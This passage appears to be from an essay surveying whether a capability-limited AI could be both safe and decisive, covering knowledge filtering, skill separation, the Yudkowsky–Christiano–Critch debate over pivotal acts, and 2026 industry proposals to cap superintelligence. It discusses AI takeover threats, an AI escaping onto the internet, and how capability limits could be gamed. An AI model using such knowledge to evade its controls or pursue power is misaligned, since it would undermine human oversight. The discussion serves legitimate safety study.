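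O'Brien and colleagues found a more serious limitation when they gave their models an open-book test. They wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts should find hard alone but trivial with a certain passage in front of them. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them, so a filtered model with a search engine could look up much of what it had never learned. This matters for the kind of AI that Mateusz wants to bound, because his laboratory assistant needs to search the literature and the internet.

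### Removing a skill

Planning is much harder to filter out than virology. Other researchers have tried to make models safer by removing toxic text, but the results were mixed, and the models sometimes became easier to manipulate. Comparing these results with their own, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

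Planning is an ability rather than a tendency, but filtering it out of the training data runs into the same problem. Recipes, novels, court judgments and bug reports all show people choosing steps towards a goal, so a filter that removed every example would leave very little text to learn from. Filtering out what a model could use to understand people would do the same, because people wrote nearly all of the text and much of it is about them. AlphaFold avoids this problem because it learned from proteins, but a laboratory assistant can't avoid it if it has to read papers, follow instructions and repair its own failed experiments.

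Mateusz describes one odd way around this, but is unsure whether it is a serious proposal. Builders could translate a large scientific library into Sumerian, train a scientist AI only on the translation, and use a weaker AI to translate its medical findings into English. If the scientist AI escaped, it would struggle to persuade anyone, and any modern Sumerian on the internet would be a warning sign. But using Sumerian would not make it any worse at planning.

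General skills may also be necessary for learning narrow ones. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrates this with small neural networks and an artificial task. The networks were trained to determine whether certain digits in a binary string contained an odd or even number of ones. Each of the four easy versions used a different set of four digits, and the hard version used all sixteen. Of 40 networks trained on both the easy and hard versions, 27 learned the hard one, but none of the 40 trained only on the hard version did, even after two billion examples. The successful networks probably managed it by learning to handle each group of four digits and then combining the results.

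If real skills build on each other in this way, people who want a narrow AI may have to train a general one and then cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this with partial success. In the artificial task, they removed the neurons that mattered least to one skill, but traces of another skill often survived. Extra training that pushed the network to use fewer neurons separated the skills cleanly. They also tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to a specialist in the programming language Python. After some retraining, it made no difference whether they had removed the neurons that seemed least relevant to Python or removed neurons at random. This suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons to keep. They didn't test whether the smaller model had lost its other abilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether it was any safer. They stress that their artificial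 task is contrived, and that in many fields people can train good specialists on narrow data alone.

Benchmark scores show how closely different abilities are correlated in released models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026, using the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The benchmarks ranged from academic knowledge to tasks that resemble paid professional work. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 would mean that they ranked the models identically, and every pair was positively correlated. A single overall score accounted for 79.4% of the variation. This is partly because newer models are better at everything, and release date alone accounted for about half of the differences in general ability.

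The pattern may have been even stronger in the past. Krakauer (2026) estimated in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one general factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning-specialised models appeared. The later figure comes from four models, so it is weak evidence that abilities are becoming less correlated.

These correlations don't show whether anyone could separate the abilities on purpose. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that they may come from a single deep ability that improves everything when it improves, or from many unrelated abilities that developers work on all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI found slight evidence for unrelated abilities in Anthropic's Claude models of the time, which were strong at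 working as agents but unexceptional at advanced mathematics.

Michaud and colleagues end with nearly the same question. If a model's intelligence is a large collection of separate circuits, people should in principle be able to transfer just the useful ones to a strong specialized model. If it comes from a single unified algorithm, a specialized model as strong as a general one may be very hard to build.

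The answer matters most for the most powerful systems. A small model that has never read any virology will probably stay ignorant of it until someone supplies the missing text, but an AI that can invent nanotechnology might work out the missing facts from everything else it knows. Yudkowsky's genie would be among the hardest AIs to keep ignorant of anything, including the human minds it has to copy.

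## Yudkowsky's case that a weak AI cannot be decisive, and the replies

Around 2015 Yudkowsky said that nobody had yet managed to describe a relevant limited AI. By June 2022 he had concluded that none exists, at least if the AI is supposed to be safe because it is weak.

### From open problem to denial

Yudkowsky still considered the question open in September 2021, when he debated alignment with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher. Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said his theory of intelligence ruled out very little, and that if anyone found a pivotal act that needed only proofs of theorems, research should switch to it at once. He imagined aliens who promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. An AI might find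 one by memorising a huge number of patterns in proofs and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as well as people do. But he knew of no real task like the one the aliens set.

Nine months later, in a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, he wrote: "There are no pivotal weak acts." A weak pivotal act is one that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky's explanation for why nobody had named one was that nothing like it exists, and that there is no reason why it should. Elsewhere in the same list he wrote only that such acts aren't known, although people had looked for them. A failed search supports that more modest statement, but the stronger one needs an argument. His has four premises:

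1. Other groups will soon be able to build an AI that could kill everyone.
2. Only a pivotal act will stop them.
3. That act requires abilities that people lack, or they could do it now without AI.
4. No AI with those abilities is passively safe, meaning safe because it lacks the power to do great harm, whatever it is trying to do.

If all four are true, no AI can be both decisive and safe through weakness.

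Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run most advanced AI. An AI would design microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every such chip on Earth. He uses this as a benchmark, not a proposal, because he thinks it takes slightly more power than the easiest act that would be enough. He told Ngo that he had another act in mind, which would be easier to align but also politically unacceptable. When somebody describes a way to make AI safe, he asks how it would help them align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. Often the answer is that their system couldn't do anything so powerful, or that it could but wouldn't be easy to align.

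This leaves room for a powerful AI that is safe by design. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which will melt down unless engineers maintain the conditions that keep it stable. He doesn't think building one is impossible in principle. He thinks researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work. Without the textbook, they have to get a dangerous system right on the first try.

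Limits could still be a large part of the design. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected the first workable solution, if there ever was one, to be 98% keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it doesn't need, and 2% getting it to think about one dangerous topic without producing a plan that kills everyone. He also mentioned restricting how much the AI can attend to at once, and raising that limit only as far as the job requires. But limits can't provide all of the safety, because the 2% includes the ability that makes the AI decisive.

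### Many contributions instead of one act

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts much of this. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that not building it would require a kind of coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were obvious. But he considers the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. Aligned AIs could help in several ways, none of which has to be decisive by itself. They could speed up alignment research and demonstrate the danger convincingly. They could also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively, for instance by fixing security flaws and making the easy profits first.

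Yudkowsky's list already answered proposals of this kind. He wrote that whatever safe and useful things a careful group does with its AI, Facebook's AI laboratory will still destroy the world six months later. He expected five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Together, Christiano's contributions have to stop the last careless developer or make the world able to survive the result, though no single contribution has to do this alone.

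Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what the world will look like when an AI becomes able to defeat humanity. Yudkowsky often describes an AI that suddenly overwhelms a world much like today's. Christiano finds this very unlikely, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, so slightly weaker systems will already have done slightly less impressive things. By the time an AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, he expects earlier AIs either to have killed people in more boring ways or to have transformed research, including research on defence. A dangerous AI would then face many capable opponents. If Christiano is right, the contributions of modest AIs have time to add up to something decisive.

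A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar argument, suggesting that a leading project with a safe AI could protect people by deploying vaccines, deterring attacks and helping rivals to compromise, without shutting anybody down. The writer then realised that safety takes time and money, so a less cautious project might overtake the leader. The safe AI that costs ten times as much to run faces the same difficulty.

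### Acts and processes

Another objection is that planning a pivotal act is harmful in itself. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch says he has met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first group with a safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force. They reasoned that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. Critch agrees with both points, except that he would replace "the first group" with "the world" in the second. He thinks this change undermines the conclusion, because the group doesn't have to stop the other projects alone. Long before it has AGI, it can show surprising AI abilities to influential outsiders who didn't believe in them, and those outsiders can help regulate the technology.

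Critch expects a company that secretly or openly plans to sabotage its competitors to run into trouble long before it can act. It will have to hire people who tolerate hostility to the rest of the world, and they will find it hard to trust outsiders or each other. When staff leave, competitors will learn of the plan, fear for their own safety and race harder. If the company does get a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Critch wants humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet, but he doesn't want AGI companies to build them.

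In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch gives an example of how the work might be shared among many parties. In the example, the internet becomes much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters can physically disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Several states and companies design, build and install the different parts. Critch calls this a pivotal process, and admits that it would require solving a great many coordination problems.

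Yudkowsky wasn't reassured. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Critch's plan only sounded less frightening than burning GPUs, he argued, because it was vaguer. To the idea that humanity should develop these emergency weapons, he replied that people should first try to get gain-of-function research banned, which ought to be vastly simpler. (Gain-of-function research makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.)

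Another critic of Critch's position distinguished between an action that is unlikely to cause a disaster and one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. When US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented any harm that bad tests might have done, but the lack of tests did much more harm. A company that refuses ever to attempt a pivotal act may likewise be less dangerous itself but leave the world less safe. This critic welcomed pivotal processes and objected only to stigmatising pivotal acts, because humanity may turn out to need one. An opponent of this view put the chance that an act planned this way would be the solution at only 2–5%.

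Critch's process would make it easier for a limited AI to be relevant. Each party might need only a fairly weak AI for its own part of the work, such as finding security flaws, and no single system would have to overpower anyone. But the process would depend on coordination that Yudkowsky thinks people lack.

### Abilities that people lack

Even if someone must perform a pivotal act, the abilities it requires might not be dangerous. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at predicting protein structures but otherwise harmless. Yudkowsky's argument is about the abilities needed to stop rivals, not every superhuman ability. Unlike proteins, rivals resist, and they are roughly as clever as the people trying to stop them.

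Yudkowsky supports the point mainly by considering candidates. Each one he has seen either takes very powerful thinking or fails to stop the next developer. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, since somebody may think of a better candidate. People may also have abilities they haven't used. Governments could physically shut down most of the world's GPUs today if they agreed to, and an AI might help them reach that agreement without being able to build anything dangerous. Yudkowsky considered a version of this, in which GPT-4 improves public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, and expected it to be "cool" but no obstacle to a careless laboratory.

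An engineer who commented on Critch's post doubted that even a superintelligence could perform a pivotal act quickly. Governments built the Stuxnet computer worm to attack a single, well-understood target, Iran's uranium centrifuges, and by the engineer's estimate it destroyed only about 10% of them. Machines that melt GPUs would be far harder to make. Their maker would have to build new factories, wait 12 to 15 weeks for standard electronic components (or a year during a shortage), and then spend months finding out why nothing worked. Competitors would notice. A weak AI would face the same delays and be less able to get around them, so this objection doesn't help the case for one. But the engineer thinks a hostile superintelligence would have to go through the same stages, which would give people more time to respond than Yudkowsky expects.

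Yudkowsky also doubts that people could train an AI on safe tasks and then have it perform a pivotal one. He argues that nobody can let an AI fail a million times at building nanotechnology, and that people would notice after a few failed attempts to burn all GPUs. Christiano thinks this misdescribes the systems that companies are likely to build. He expects early AIs to learn many small tasks with quick feedback and then combine them in large collaborative projects, with many humans involved at first. One commenter thought Christiano had misread Yudkowsky's point. On the commenter's reading, an AI trained on small tasks either stays too weak for nanotechnology or develops general intelligence and becomes dangerous when someone asks it to do more. The red-car argument concerns the same problem, and nobody knows at what point between small tasks and large ones it starts to apply.

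### Could an AI solve alignment first?

Ngo suggested alignment research as the pivotal act. He argued that evolution had shaped human brains very little for science and a great deal for gaining power, so an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Training might also leave out some of what an AI needs to pursue power, such as the ability to follow a plan for months. An AI could then be a brilliant scientist for a few hours or days but lose track of what it was doing after a week.

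Yudkowsky accepted the comparison between science and conquest, but he thought people who don't know what the two have in common would always overestimate how far they could be separated. Even mathematicians pursue goals, because proving a large theorem means choosing smaller ones to prove first. He also pointed out that restrictions learned in training may not last. By his recollection, one language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens turned out to work on stretches of 4,000.

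Yudkowsky considered theorem-proving much safer than science. A computer can check a proof, and the AI doesn't need to know that a physical world exists. A scientist has to form hypotheses about that world and often has to plan experiments, which means searching for actions that will have particular effects. People then have to understand and judge the results. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that only studied data from a particle collider that people had built and run would be less dangerous than an active scientist, but he couldn't see how it would save the world.

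Yudkowsky thought it would be even more dangerous to have an AI do alignment research than nanotechnology, because it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. His genie that uploads researchers was meant to avoid this by leaving the alignment problem to human minds.

Christiano is more hopeful, and expects AIs to start generating ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes well before they can double the speed of AI research. By the time they can double it, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He also expects them to be better at research than at manipulating people, since companies will train them mainly for research and build tools and teams for it.

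Christiano acknowledges that speed alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work at today's pace, and dangerous AI needs five. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment takes five years and dangerous AI two and a half, so alignment still comes too late. The help is decisive only if AI speeds up alignment research much more than other AI research, or if developers use the AI for alignment and hold back on everything else. Holding back may be hard. In the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, somebody said the main difficulty is stopping at an AI that can do research by itself but is not yet much more capable than humans, because steady improvement up to that point leads to a jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it.

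The mathematical results of 2026 support part of Christiano's view. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it were about as clever as a "village idiot", but he worried more about one at Einstein's level. In November 2026 Alpöge used a general-purpose model to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified, and no catastrophe followed. AI can therefore be extremely useful in at least one field before it becomes uncontrollable. But Yudkowsky had considered this field the safest, and Lean could check every step.

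No tool like Lean exists for checking that an AI is aligned, so people would have to judge the AI's alignment research themselves. Christiano thinks they could, because in almost every field checking an answer is much easier than finding it. That is a good general rule, but he lists exceptions in the same post. An AI trained on human judgements will eventually learn to reproduce human errors, and some harmful actions may have no recognisable consequences for many years. A flawed alignment proposal could easily be one of these exceptions.

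### If states halted general AI

All of this, like Arbital's version of the problem, assumes that rivals will keep developing AI. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky recalls writing fiction about a world that shut down its computer industry and made powerful machines only at one hidden base. "Earth was never going to go down that route," he says. In his 2022 list, he writes that if the large developers all hold back, they only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely everywhere.

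By March 2023 he was publicly calling for almost exactly that, an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs with no exceptions for governments or armies. He added that if he could write the laws himself, he might allow AIs trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, provided they were not trained on internet text and their training stopped before they began to talk or plan. He would drop this exception if it complicated matters at all.

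This biology-only AI is the clearest example of how a halt would change the original problem. Yudkowsky had dismissed this kind of limited AI as irrelevant because it does nothing to stop anyone else, but under an effective ban it wouldn't have to. It could help with slower ways out of the dilemma, such as making people more intelligent so that they can solve alignment themselves. One defender of pivotal acts no longer thinks using AI for such an act is the best way forward, and now favors a similar plan of banning dangerous technology internationally and improving humans until some future generation can handle the problem. An AI that is good at biology would not need to outwit the whole world to be useful, though it could still help someone make a weapon.

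The halt would then be the decisive step, and people would have to take it without relying on the AI. A lasting treaty could even count as a pivotal act as defined in Arbital's *Pivotal act*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for an international ban in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI researchers have also drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI. Because the parties don't trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify their use. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using current AI systems that are safe. Those systems would be the limited AIs, though far more general than a biology program.

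Some people in the industry have begun to ask for help with slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories of a July statement, including senior executives, wanted the US government to help build the tools needed to do so. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, where they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase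 in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

This is much weaker than the halt Yudkowsky wants. Altman and Brockman consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and their limits would apply to systems that might already be well beyond human ability. Such systems would not be passively safe, so their developers would still have to align them. An agreement among the leading companies also wouldn't bind anyone who stayed out of it. But if it held, a careful developer would have less reason to fear falling behind by limiting its AI.

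The companies would also need a way to measure how capable an AI is. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model's prediction of the next token is roughly as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

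Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at carrying out long plans without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while building the kind of agent the limit was meant to prevent.
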